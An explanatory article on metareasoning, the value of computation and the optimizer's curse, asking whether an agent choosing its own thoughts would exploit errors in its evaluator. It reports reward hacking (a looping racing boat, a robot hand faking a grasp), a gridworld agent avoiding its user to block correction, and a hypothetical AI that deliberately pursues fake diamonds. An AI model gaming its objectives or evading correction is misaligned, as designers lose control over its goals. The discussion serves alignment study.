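# Would an agent that chooses its own lines of thought exploit errors in its own values?

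## The question and the ideas it rests on

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is a person, an animal or a program that chooses between actions according to how well it expects each to turn out. Thinking takes time and effort, so an agent with a hard problem also has to decide what to think about next. For example, a chemist who wants to make diamonds can read about high-pressure presses or about growing crystals from hot gas, and that choice may matter as much as the lab work that follows. The choice matters even more if the agent's way of telling good results from bad ones has mistakes in it, because some lines of thought lead to results that the agent would misjudge. Would an agent that is free to choose its own thoughts follow such a line of thought or avoid it?

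In one thought experiment, engineers try to build an AI system that makes as many diamonds as it can, but the system they build also counts a certain kind of fake as a diamond. It can spend its next stretch of thinking simulating another mind that is cleverer than itself and possibly hostile, researching how to make diamonds, or researching how to make the fakes. It rejects the simulation because the other mind might trick it. It then sees that the same effort yields far more fakes than diamonds, so it chooses to research the fakes.

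The diamond case comes from a reply to DragonGod, a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong. In February 2023 DragonGod asked whether the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be "adversarially robust", meaning that they hold up even when something is searching for a way to break them. In the diamond case, only the system itself is searching. People who disagree about the case often use the same words for different things, so the terms need careful definition.

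### Plans, evaluators and search

A plan is a sequence of steps that an agent considers before carrying any of them out, such as catching the eight o'clock bus, seeing the dentist, and buying bread on the way home. A plan can also include steps of thinking. In the plan "read the reviews for half an hour, then pick a hotel", the first step changes very little except what the planner knows.

An evaluator is the part of an agent that scores plans or outcomes and so guides its choices. When a diner reads a menu and feels drawn to the soup, the evaluator is whatever produces that attraction. In an AI system, the evaluator may be a separate network that estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation, or it may not be clearly separate from the rest of the system.

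The simplest way to use an evaluator is exhaustive search: score every possible plan and take the one with the highest score. If P is the set of all plans and E(p) is the score of plan p, the agent picks

p* = argmax E(p), with p ranging over P,

where "argmax" means the plan at which the score is greatest. A diner choosing one dinner from a menu of thirty dishes could actually do this. For a week of dinners there are 30^7 combinations, about 22 billion, and nobody does. Exhaustive search is still a popular idealisation of planning, since looking at one more plan seems harmless. If the new plan is worse than the best so far, the agent can ignore it.

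Exhaustive search over P is riskier when P contains fooling inputs, which are plans or thoughts that get high scores because they trigger errors in the evaluator. The usual term in machine learning is "adversarial inputs". For example, a salesman's pitch for a holiday flat raises the buyer's opinion of the flat without changing the flat. Simulating a hostile mind in enough detail carries the same danger, because the agent has to work through the arguments that mind would produce, and one of them might make a terrible plan look superb. Exhaustive search scores the fooling inputs along with everything else in P, and if one of them scores highest, the agent acts on it.

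An agent that does not score everything needs some way of deciding what to score. This is part of metareasoning, which means working out which computations to run, in what order, and when to stop and act. Metareasoning takes place at the meta level, where an agent reasons about its own reasoning, while object-level reasoning is about what to do in the world. A chess player with five minutes left works at the object level when comparing a knight move with a rook move, and at the meta level when deciding to spend another minute on the knight move and no more time on the rook move. The diamond-maker's three options all lie at the meta level, so none of them makes a diamond.

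### Errors by whose lights?

To call a score an error is to measure it against somebody's standard, and the agent and its designers may have different ones.

An error by the agent's own standards is a score that the agent would reject if it understood how the score arose. King Midas makes such an error in the myth that Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) retell in an article for the AI company DeepMind. He asks that anything he touches turn to gold, and soon finds that this includes his food and drink. He rates the wish highly because he overlooks this effect, and he can recognize the mistake using the values he already has.

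An error by the designers' lights is a score that the agent stands by but its designers did not intend. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) recount a famous case in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about machine learning systems that surprised their makers. Researchers trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and rewarded it with the game's points, assuming that a good score would mean a finished race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, the program scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The game had counted the points correctly, and a fuller understanding of where they came from would not have lowered the score.

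One plan can contain both kinds of error, and a little arithmetic keeps them apart. Let E(p) be the agent's score for a plan, E′(p) the score it would give once it understood how the first one arose, and D(p) the score its designers would give. Then

E(p) − D(p) = [E(p) − E′(p)] + [E′(p) − D(p)].

The first bracket is the error by the agent's standards, and the second is the error by the designers' standards. Suppose the diamond-maker expects a plan to yield 100 diamonds. It checks its work and finds that a calculation error added 30, which leaves 70. Fifty of those 70 are fakes, so the designers would value the plan at 20. The total overestimate is 80. The agent has every reason to want to know about the calculation error of 30, but no obvious reason to do anything about the 50 fakes.

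The weak point in this division is E′, because it is unclear how much the agent must understand before its verdict counts. An agent with a vague idea of what a diamond is might learn about the fakes and decide that it never wanted them, which would move the 50 into the first bracket. The three-option case rules this out by stipulating that the system's values count the fakes in full, even when it knows exactly what they are.

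The term "fooling input" is ambiguous in the same way. A plan to make fakes triggers an error in the evaluator if we judge it by the designers' intentions, but if we judge it by the agent's own values, the plan is good and the evaluator hasn't been fooled.

### Exploiting an error and repairing it

An agent that looks for errors in its evaluator may be trying to exploit them or to fix them. Krakovna and colleagues use the name "specification gaming" for behaviour that meets the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. One of their examples is a student who copies another student's homework and is rewarded for the right answers without learning anything. A teacher who tried to work out how someone could get full marks without learning the material would find the same loophole, but would use it to set a better exercise.

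Dharna and colleagues describe a case in which a program exploited an error in its reward and a person corrected it. A programmer named Whidden trained a program to play the video game Pokémon Red. To encourage it to explore, he rewarded it for every screen that looked unlike those it had already seen. The program left the starting room, reached a spot in the first town with moving water, flowers and passers-by, and stayed there, because the animation kept producing new screens without any effort on its part. Whidden worked out what was happening and raised the threshold for what counted as new. The program then explored the rest of the map.

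Here the program exploited the flaw and a person repaired it. An agent that chooses its own thoughts has both roles, since it has the faulty evaluator and also decides what to do about the faults. For such an agent, "avoiding one's own errors" should mean not acting on a plan whose appeal depends on a mistake. The agent still has to think about its mistakes, because otherwise it would never correct them.

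### Fooling an evaluator and tampering with it

An agent can also get a high score by interfering with the system that scores it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses "reward tampering" for an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward, and expressly excludes gaming a reward function. One of its real examples is a set of experiments from the 1950s in which researchers placed an electrode in the pleasure centre of a rat's brain and gave the rat a button to switch it on. The rats pressed the button until they forgot to eat and sleep. The current raised the reward directly, without the rats having to find a plan that looked better than it was.

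*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes much the same distinction for systems in which a learned "reward model" stands in for human judgement. An agent games the reward model when it exploits a mistake in it, for instance by crafting an input that the model scores too highly. It tampers when it bypasses or changes the model. A better reward model would in principle end gaming, but it would not by itself stop an agent that can bypass the model. The paper concedes that preventing gaming this way may in practice be the weakest point of the whole approach.

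Conversely, a cure for tampering can leave fooling untouched. One cure that Everitt and colleagues analyse is to have the agent judge possible futures by its current reward function, whatever reward function it would have in those futures. Consider a man who wants a million dollars and could take a drug that would make him believe he had it. If he judges the drugged future by his present standards, he finds no money in it and turns the drug down, however contented it would have made him. But suppose his present standards don't distinguish real banknotes from counterfeits. Then a plan to print a million dollars gets a high score even though nobody has tampered with his evaluator. So does a swindler's scheme that he mistakes for a sound investment. He would regret the swindle once he understood it, but not the counterfeits, because by his standards they are as good as real money.

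In the same paper's toy world, a program moves about a small grid and pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its initial reward setting wrongly favours rocks, and visiting the user would correct the setting. One version of the program judges futures by its current setting and foresees how a correction would change its later behaviour. It leaves the setting alone, walks around the user and gathers rocks. Everitt and colleagues count even this detour as tampering, since it blocks the correction. Another version also judges by its current setting but plans as though no correction would affect its later actions. It has no incentive to avoid the user, so the correction happens and it gathers diamonds. In both cases, the information that rocks are wrong has to come from the user, because judging by the current setting does not supply it.

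The line between fooling and tampering is sometimes blurry. Dharna and colleagues describe a robot hand that learned from people who watched video clips and judged which attempt came closer to grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. Dharna and colleagues classify this as gaming a flawed objective. But Everitt and colleagues' definition of tampering also includes inappropriate influence over the information that reaches the reward function, and getting in front of the camera looks much like that.

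The question about chosen thoughts is far from this border. It concerns errors in the evaluator that an agent consults while it plans, and involves no wires or cameras. A plan can trigger these errors merely because the agent has thought of it. The evaluator need not be a separate object. For example, someone who makes decisions by asking what their late grandmother would have said can think of plans that the imagined grandmother would wrongly approve of, even though the real one is no longer alive to be tampered with.

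### Two rival answers

The boat, the flower-watcher and the robot hand are evidence that evaluators have errors and that optimisation finds them. They are weaker evidence about an agent that picks its own lines of thought, because the programs found those tricks by trial and error during training. Nothing in the accounts suggests that any of them foresaw where a line of thought would lead and then decided whether to pursue it.

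There are two rival answers for an agent that can choose its own lines of thought. The hopeful one is that a reflective agent, meaning one that can predict the results of its own thinking, avoids its evaluator's errors because plans that score well only through those errors do not bring about the things the agent values. The other is that such an agent avoids those plans but then directs its research toward proxies, which are things that its evaluator counts as the goal but its designers do not, and that are easier to produce than what the designers intended.

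These answers conflict less than they first appear to, because the hopeful one is most plausible for what the agent itself would consider errors, while the other is only about what the designers would consider errors. Both assume that an agent can estimate the value of a line of thought before following it.

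## How to put a value on a computation before running it

Before following a line of thought, an agent can often list the possible results and estimate roughly how likely each one is, even though it cannot know which it will get. Similarly, a house buyer doesn't know what the surveyor will find, but may know that one survey in ten finds something bad enough to call off the sale. If the buyer also has a rough idea of what a bad purchase would cost, they can estimate how much the survey is worth. An agent can estimate the value of an hour of thinking in the same way.

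The value of a computation is how much it is expected to improve the action the agent chooses, minus what the agent loses by spending time on it. By this definition, a computation that is sure to leave the choice unchanged has a negative value, however much the agent learns from it.

### From chess to intensive care

The method grew out of work on the value of information. In 1966 the decision theorist Ronald Howard showed how to calculate what a piece of information is worth to someone making a decision. James Matheson noted in 1968 that the same calculation applies to analysis, which also uses resources and may change the decision. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) recounts that the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed using the idea that same year to control a chess program's search. A chess program can't look at every continuation, so it has to choose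 which ones to examine.

*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) credits Good with distinguishing Type I rationality, which follows the rules of decision theory however much time and effort the calculations take, from Type II rationality, which takes that time and effort into account. The paper defines the "expected value of computation" as the net change in utility that an agent can expect from further computing, and applies it to a program that gives medical advice.

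In their example, a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing. If her lungs are failing, she may go into cardiac arrest unless she is treated at once. If she is only in mild distress, a mechanical ventilator could harm her, because weaning a patient with lung disease off the machine can take a long time, and a long hospital stay brings a risk of pneumonia. She should go on the ventilator only if the probability that her lungs are failing is above a certain threshold.

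The program calculates this probability from a network of 37 linked medical variables. It starts with a range of 0 to 1 and narrows it. In a typical run, the range halved in width about every 36 seconds, so after 72 seconds it is about 0.25 wide. If the whole range now lies above the threshold, the program can stop, because a more exact figure would not change its advice. Horvitz and his co-authors found that in their sample cases the answer could cross the threshold well before the computation was complete. In their model, a minute spent computing harms the patient only if she needs the ventilator.

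### The true benefit and the agent's estimate

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the idea its standard form in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), which treats computations as actions. At every moment the agent has a default action, which it would take if it had to stop thinking, and a set of computations it could run first. *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2002) describes the ideal procedure, in which the agent keeps running the computation with the highest expected net value until none has a positive expected net value, then takes the default action.

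The theory contains two different quantities that both go by the name "value of computation". One is the true benefit. Let S be a computation, a₀ the action the agent would choose without it, and a_S the action it would choose after it. Let U(a) be how good action a really is, and c(S) the cost of the thinking in the same units. Then

true benefit of S = U(a_S) − U(a₀) − c(S).

An agent can't use this formula to decide whether to run S. It would need to know a_S, which it finds out only by running S, and it would need to know U, which it can only estimate. What it does have is the scores from its evaluator. Let E(a) be the score that the evaluator gives to action a now, and E_S(a) the score that it will give after S. The agent's estimate is

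estimated value of S = average of [max E_S(a)] − max E(a) − c(S).

Each "max" is the highest score among the available actions. The average is over the possible results of S, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. The true benefit contains only utilities and the estimate contains only scores, so relating the two requires an argument.

After thinking, the agent takes the action that then has the highest score. If that score is right on average, the average utility of the chosen action equals the average highest score after thinking. If the agent's present scores are also right on average, the average utility of the default action equals the highest present score. The estimate then equals the true benefit of thinking, averaged over everything that might happen.

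This works only if the agent's scores meet two conditions. First, the scores must be consistent over time, meaning that the agent's present estimate equals the average of the estimates it expects to hold after thinking (the trust condition). An accountant who expects next week's audit to cut the profit figure by a tenth on average should cut it by a tenth today. Second, the scores must be accurate, which consistency doesn't guarantee. A wine critic who overrates wine in heavy bottles will, on average, give those wines the same scores tomorrow as today, and the scores will still be too high.

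Russell and Wefald's own version of the estimate, as Schut and Wooldridge report it, subtracts the score that the current favourite is expected to have after the thinking, whereas the formula above subtracts the score it has now. The two scores are equal if the trust condition holds but can differ if it fails, and an agent could then get different answers about whether to think, depending on which version it used.

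### A worked example

Suppose an agent can take action A, which scores 10, or action B, which scores 8. If it acts now, it takes A. It could first think about B, and it expects this to move B's score to 14 with probability 0.4 or to 4 with probability 0.6. The trust condition holds for B, because 0.4 × 14 + 0.6 × 4 = 8.

If B comes out at 14, the agent switches to B. If B comes out at 4, it stays with A and its score of 10. The average of the higher score is therefore

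0.4 × 14 + 0.6 × 10 = 11.6,

which is 1.6 more than the 10 it could have had without thinking. If the thinking costs 0.5, its estimated value is 1.1, and the agent should go ahead.

If the scores are right, the true benefit is either a gain of 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, when B turns out well, or a loss of 0.5, when it doesn't. The average is 0.4 × 3.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. Because this is positive, the agent is right to think, even though it will have wasted its time in 60% of cases.

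The gain of 1.6 comes entirely from the chance that B overtakes A. Russell (1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, gives the general formula for thinking about an action other than the current favourite:

expected gain = ∫ (x − α) p(x) dx, for x from α to infinity,

where α is the score of the current favourite and p(x) is the probability density of the rival's new score. In the example only one result lies above α = 10, so the integral reduces to 0.4 × (14 − 10). If A scored 15 instead of 10, the agent could learn just as much about B, but no result would make it switch, and the thinking would be worth −0.5.

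By contrast, the value of thinking more about the favourite comes entirely from the chance of bad news. Suppose that a closer look at A would move its score to 13 or 7 with equal probability. The 13 adds nothing to the value of looking, since the agent was going to take A anyway. If the score drops to 7, the agent switches to B and gets 8, so the expected gain is 0.5 × (8 − 7) = 0.5. This gives some hope that a reflective agent will catch its own mistakes, as long as its evaluator would recognise the bad news.

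Russell and Wefald tested the theory on the board game Othello. Their program chose search steps in order of estimated value, and its opponent used alpha-beta search, a standard method that explores possible continuations to a fixed depth and skips branches that cannot affect the result. They report in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* that their program won soundly while examining significantly fewer positions. Russell later refined the method so that the program could consider one reply at a time instead of all replies at once. The refined program won six games to two against an alpha-beta search six moves deep, and it examined about 76,000 positions compared with its opponent's roughly 4.6 million. Eight games are too few to show much about which program played better, but the sixtyfold difference in positions examined is unlikely to be due to chance.

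### The one-step shortcut

The estimate above assumes that the agent acts as soon as it finishes S, but it might go on to think about something else. Schut and Wooldridge illustrate this with a chief executive considering an unpopular policy such as closing factories. The executive could run a rough simulation of the business first and, if the results were unclear, a more detailed one. The rough simulation might then be worth running mainly because it shows whether the detailed one is needed. To value the rough simulation properly, the executive would have to consider every sequence of further simulations and the decision that each might lead to.

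Russell and Wefald avoided this with two simplifications. Their programs considered only single steps of computation, and they valued each step as if it would be the last before acting. Later authors call this rule "myopic" or "meta-greedy". It takes little computation to apply, and it works well when each computation helps less than the one before. But Russell and Wefald showed that the assumption behind it does not hold in general.

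The rule fails when changing the agent's mind takes more than one thought. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2018) describes an emergency manager who has to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. The penalty is 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for not evacuating one that the tornado hits hard. Before the manager runs any simulations, each city has a 10 percent chance of a hard hit. Not evacuating a city therefore has an expected penalty of 2, so the manager should evacuate.

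In their model, one reassuring simulation lowers the chance of a hard hit to 5 percent. The expected cost of staying is then 20 × 0.05 = 1, the same as the cost of evacuating, so a single simulation can't improve the decision and the one-step rule gives it no value. But a second reassuring simulation would lower the chance to 3.3 percent and the expected cost of staying to 0.67, which is 0.33 less than the cost of evacuating. The probability that both simulations are reassuring is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, so the pair is worth about 0.285. A manager who follows the one-step rule evacuates the city without running either.

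Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the one-step rule recommends another computation, the best possible policy would also continue. An agent following the rule therefore never thinks for too long, but it may stop too early. For example, it can act on a flawed plan when finding the flaw would take two computations, even if both would be quick.

### Thinking as a sequence of decisions

The way to remove the shortcut is to treat a whole episode of thinking as one problem with many steps. Hay and colleagues do this with a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of choices made one after another under uncertainty. Such a model consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and rewards. When the subject is thinking, these become the following:

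- A state is the record of all computations so far and their results.
- An action is either to run another computation or to stop.
- Each computation brings a reward of −c, its cost, and moves the agent to a new state according to its result.
- Stopping brings a reward equal to the highest expected utility among the real actions, given everything the agent has worked out.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Its value is the average of the highest expected utility at the moment of stopping, minus c times the number of computations. The best policy has the highest value. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) extends this formulation to human exploration in simple gambling tasks, and *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) applies it to reasoning in language models.

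Under the best policy, the expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Perfect information means knowing the true utility of every action before choosing. In the example of A and B, suppose A is certainly worth 10 and B is worth either 14 or 4. Knowing B's true value before choosing is then worth 1.6, so if each computation costs 0.5, the agent should expect to run at most 3.2 computations on average.

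In some cases, the number of simulations worth running also has a strict limit. Suppose one option succeeds with a known probability λ, while the other has an unknown success rate, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The agent can learn about the unknown option by simulating it. Hay and colleagues proved that the best policy runs at most λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 simulations, where c is the utility lost by running each one. With λ = 0.5, the limit is 22 simulations when c = 0.01 and 247 when c = 0.001.

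In other cases there is no such limit. Suppose that the known option succeeds half the time and the other succeeds either one time in three or two times in three, with equal probability. If each simulation uses little enough computation, the best policy is to keep simulating the second option as long as the numbers of successes and failures differ by at most one. The next two results can always cancel out and leave the agent where it was, so no fixed number of simulations is certain to be enough. The chance that the agent is still simulating falls quickly as the run gets longer, and the agent eventually stops with probability one. But by then it may have used more computation than the decision was worth. Continuing was still rational at every step, because the agent could not recover the computation it had already used by stopping.

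Hay and colleagues also showed that the value of a line of thought can depend on options it isn't about. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between three options. The first is worth −1.5 or 1.5, the second is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and in each case the two values are equally likely. The third has a known value. The agent can check the true value of the first or the second option, but each check subtracts 0.2 from its payoff. If the known option is worth 0, the agent should check the first option, because finding 1.5 there would beat the second option's average of 1. If the known option is worth 1, it should check the second, because it can take the known option if the second turns out to be worth only 0.25.

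The sequential view also shows how thinking differs from trial and error. Many game-playing programs choose which moves to simulate with rules designed for slot machines, where every pull costs money and a sensible gambler soon gives up on machines that look bad. But simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Hay and colleagues point out that the gambling rules therefore give too little exploration to options that currently look poor, and that they don't specify when to stop. For Go, they built a program that used estimates of the value of information to choose between its possible next moves and to decide when to stop simulating. With 10,000 simulations per move on a small board, it won 64 percent of its games against the same program using the gambling rule.

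Unlike a gambling loss, a simulated disaster harms nobody, so an agent with a faulty evaluator can safely think about plans that it would never want to carry out. This is true only if the thinking affects nothing except what the agent knows.

### Why nobody computes the exact answer

The best policy exists in theory, but finding it is usually infeasible. Callaway and colleagues studied small planning problems laid out as branching trees, in which each point hides a reward of 1 or −1 and the agent can give up some reward to reveal it. A tree with three levels of branching has 15 points. Each point can be unknown, good or bad, so there are 3^15 possible states of knowledge, about 14 million. With one more level, there are 31 points and more than 600 trillion states of knowledge. They computed the best policy for trees of two and three levels but did not attempt larger ones, which would have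 taken well over six hours each.

Dividing computing time between several problems can be hard even when you can predict exactly what each minute would achieve. Suppose a newspaper company receives its orders at midnight and has until five in the morning to improve its delivery routes in several cities. If each extra minute spent on a city helps less than the minute before, the task is manageable, and Schut and Wooldridge describe a scheduling procedure by Mark Boddy and Thomas Dean that is provably the best in such cases. If improvements come in sudden jumps, the task becomes computationally hard, meaning that no known method solves every instance quickly.

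Estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation, and it takes time that the agent could have spent on the original problem. If the agent also has to decide whether the estimate is worth making, it needs a further estimate, which leads to an infinite regress. Eric Horvitz discussed this problem in a section on "metametareasoning" in his dissertation, *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources* (1990), and listed it among the open problems in the last chapter. He and John Breese also studied how to divide resources between metareasoning and the reasoning it controls, in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (1990).

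In practice, people stop the regress by using a rule that takes little computation at the top level. Horvitz and colleagues suggested working out strategies in advance, so that the agent only has to apply them when time is short. In the tornado problem, choosing the next simulation took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while running one took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Callaway and colleagues calculated that even if choosing took much longer, metareasoning would leave the manager time for at most one fewer simulation. An agent whose thoughts take about as much computation as choosing between them would gain less from metareasoning.

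Russell and others proposed a more radical answer in the 1990s, called "bounded optimality". They asked which program is best, rather than which computation, given the machine the program has to run on and the environment it will face. The best program may use metareasoning or simply react. This moves the regress out of the agent, because its designers or a training process now search for a good program. It also means that the agent chooses its thoughts by a rule that came from outside it, and if the rule overlooks a kind of mistake, the agent may never notice.

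### Learning which thoughts are worth having

People seem to be good at choosing what to think about, even though they can't be solving the exact problem either. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 games to 2.5. Callaway and colleagues note that Deep Blue evaluated 200 million positions per second, while Kasparov evaluated about three. Psychological research suggests that people learn from experience which kinds of thought tend to be useful, and the researchers set out to give a program the same ability.

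Their method starts from the fact that the exact value of a computation is hard to find but easy to bracket. If more thinking never makes the decision worse on average, the improvement from a computation and everything after it is at least what the agent would gain by acting straight after that one computation. It is at most what the agent would gain from perfect information. The method approximates the value of a computation as

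w₁ × (gain from one step) + w₂ × (gain from perfect information) + w₃ × (gain from perfect information about the relevant facts) − w₄ × (cost).

The "relevant facts" are those that the computation bears on, such as the danger to one city. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1, while w₄ is at least 1 to allow for the resources that further thinking would use. The program tries different weights on many practice problems and keeps the ones that earn the highest average reward. After that, it can choose a thought just by evaluating this formula for each candidate.

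The researchers tested the method on three kinds of problem. The simplest was deciding when to stop gathering evidence and make a yes-or-no prediction. Across the whole range of penalties for thinking, the learned policy scored at most 5.19 percent below the best possible policy, and it beat the one-step rule by 20.3 percent on average. The other problems were choosing between two to five options with unknown success rates, and planning a path through a tree of two to six levels. The average scores, after subtracting the penalty for thinking, were as follows.

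| Way of choosing computations | Choosing between options | Planning in a tree |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible policy | 0.660 | not computed for larger trees |
| Learned policy | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Considers many steps, but about one option at a time | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| One-step rule | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| General-purpose deep learning | 0.58 | not tested |
| Thinks as much as it can | 0.20 | −1.740 |

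The learned policy reached 99.1 percent of the best possible score in choosing between options. In planning, it reached 98.4 percent on the trees small enough for comparison. The bottom row shows that when thinking is penalized, an agent that never stops early can do worse than one that doesn't think at all. The policy that looks at one option at a time comes from Hay and colleagues. It does slightly better than the learned policy in the first column, but it takes much more computing, and Callaway and colleagues had to adapt it for planning.

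In these toy problems, the program had an exact model of how its own computations work, so it knew the probability of every result that a thought might have. A real agent would lack such a model, and the researchers name this as a limitation. Predicting where a line of thought will lead, when it may be about something the agent has never considered, is harder than any of these tests. Even so, the results make it reasonable to suppose that an agent could choose its thoughts well without working out the ideal policy.

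### Where the utilities come from

The theory accounts well for one kind of error, in which an agent's score for an action can differ from the action's real utility because the agent has not thought enough. More thinking tends to close this gap. In the earlier notation, U corresponds to E′, the score the agent would give if it understood everything relevant. Neither formula includes D, the designers' score. If an agent's own values count fake diamonds in full, so does the U it uses to calculate the value of its research.

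The theory assumes that the evaluator is reliable, even where it could be wrong by the agent's own standards. The Othello programs and their opponents scored positions with the same function, so that the games would compare only their search methods. If that function had overrated some kind of position, both sides would have made the same mistake, and better-chosen computations could have led to those positions with less effort. In the ventilator problem, the program computed the probability of lung failure but took the utilities of treating and not treating as input. Callaway and colleagues based the reward for stopping on the program's own estimate of its gain, and a footnote adds that this matches the real reward on average if the agent's model is unbiased. A score of 99.1 percent therefore measures how well a program chooses its computations when its estimates can be trusted.

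The estimate in the example of A and B would still have been 1.1 if the 14 had been an error caused by the thinking itself. An agent could add "check the evaluator" to its list of possible computations, but it would have to use the evaluator's current scores to decide whether the check was worth the time.

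## When more thinking makes the choice worse

In the example of A and B, the agent thought about one rival to its favourite and accepted the resulting scores without adjusting them. When an agent compares many options this way, the one with the highest score is likely to be overrated, even if the evaluator is right on average about every option. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the "optimizer's curse" in a 2006 paper on decision analysis.

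### The optimizer's curse

Their illustration, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth zero. Each option's score is its true worth plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so someone who picks the highest-scoring option and trusts its score overestimates its worth by 0.85 on average.

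For two options, the overestimate takes only a few lines to work out. The higher of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them. The two errors average zero, so the winner's expected overestimate is half the expected gap. The difference between the errors is itself normal, with a standard deviation of √2, and its size averages 2/√π, or about 1.13. Half of that is about 0.56. For n options,

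expected overestimate = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ(x) is the probability density of an error of size x and Φ(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x. The integrand combines the density of one error at x with the chance that the other n − 1 errors all fall below it, and the factor n is there because any of the options could be the winner. The result is about 1.54 for 10 options, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

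This can happen even when some options are better than others. The top-scoring option scores at least as high as the truly best option and is worth at most as much. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the error in the best option's score. That error averages zero, so the top-scoring option's overestimate averages zero or more, whatever the options are truly worth.

The curse weakens as the options' true worths differ more. The 2006 paper included figures for three options with evenly spaced true worths, but a mistake in the simulation made the curse look milder than it is. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) changes the expected overestimate from 0.22 to 0.54 when neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation of the error. At that spacing, the best option gets the highest score 73 percent of the time. When neighbours differ by three standard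 deviations, the overestimate is 0.07 and the best option gets the highest score 98 percent of the time.

An agent can choose well and still be disappointed. Suppose that the true worths of plans also vary, with a normal distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the errors are as before. The best-scoring plan out of 10 then has an average score of 2.18 and an average worth of 1.09. For the best of 1,000, the averages are 4.58 and 2.29, so both the overestimate and the worth of the chosen plan more than double. As long as every score is equally reliable, an agent that considers more plans will be more disappointed but also better off.

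### Correcting the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat a score as evidence about an option's worth. Suppose that options of some kind are worth m on average, that their true worths have a standard deviation of τ, and that the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of σ. If both distributions are normal, the best estimate for an option with score s is

corrected score = m + k(s − m), where k = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

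The correction moves each score towards the average, and moves it further when the errors are large compared with the real differences. In the last example k is one half, so the winner's 2.18 becomes 1.09 and its 4.58 becomes 2.29. These equal the average true worths, so on average there is no disappointment.

The correction can change the agent's choice only when some scores are less reliable than others, because otherwise it leaves their order unchanged. Suppose a traveller knows that hotels in a town are worth 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. One hotel scores 9 from hundreds of reviews, with an error of about 1. Another scores 11 from two reviews, with an error of about 4. The corrected scores are 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 8.2 and 5 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.2, so a traveller who books the hotel with the higher raw score can expect to be 2 worse off.

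The correction needs the right values of τ and σ. If the traveller thinks the two reviews are as reliable as the hundreds of reviews, the 11 becomes 9.8 and the traveller still books the worse hotel. A wrong prior, meaning what the traveller believes about hotels before seeing any scores, causes similar errors. If the hotels in this town are nearly all alike, with a standard deviation of 0.5, a score of 9 from hundreds of reviews justifies an estimate of only 5.8, but the traveller still expects 8.2.

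One way to get a better prior is to estimate it from the options themselves. If scores vary much more than errors alone would explain, the rest of the variation probably reflects real differences between the options. Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which is based on this idea. According to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the paper "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees" took the same approach a year after theirs and went almost unnoticed.

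Estimating the size of past errors doesn't help much against rare, very large errors, and fooling inputs may cause errors of this kind. The plans in the earlier example have a mean worth of 0. Suppose that one in a thousand of them is a fooling input, which is worth 0 but gets a score of 50. The agent takes whichever plan scores highest.

| Plans scored | Average worth of the winner without fooling inputs | Chance of meeting a fooling input | Average worth of the winner with fooling inputs |
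|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 9.5% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

Scoring 100 plans instead of 10 still improves the choice, but scoring more than 100 makes it worse. An agent that scores 10,000 plans does no better than one that picks at random.

The correction would work here if the agent knew about the fooling inputs, because it would then treat a score of 50 as a sign that the plan is worthless. But suppose it has learned about its errors by checking 100 past plans. There is a 90 percent chance that none was a fooling input, in which case the agent will think its errors have a standard deviation of about 1. It will correct the 50 to 25 and still prefer that plan to everything else. The more plans an agent scores, the more its choice depends on the far end of the error distribution, where it has the least experience.

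There is some evidence that corrections of this sort are more robust in practice than the example suggests. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested a related method in simulations and on real data at the technology company Meta. It removed more bias than existing methods did, even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong. This is encouraging for anyone who can compare many past estimates with actual outcomes, but less so for a kind of error that has never come up, because no record of past estimates would contain it.

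### Where the options come from

The table uses an assumed rate of one fooling input per thousand plans, but the actual rate depends on how the agent comes up with plans. In the forum discussion that produced the diamond case, one participant illustrated this with a face classifier, a program that scores how much an image looks like a face. The classifier has errors, so some meaningless patterns of pixels get extremely high scores. If you search all possible images and favour high scores strongly enough, you should expect to end up with one of those patterns.

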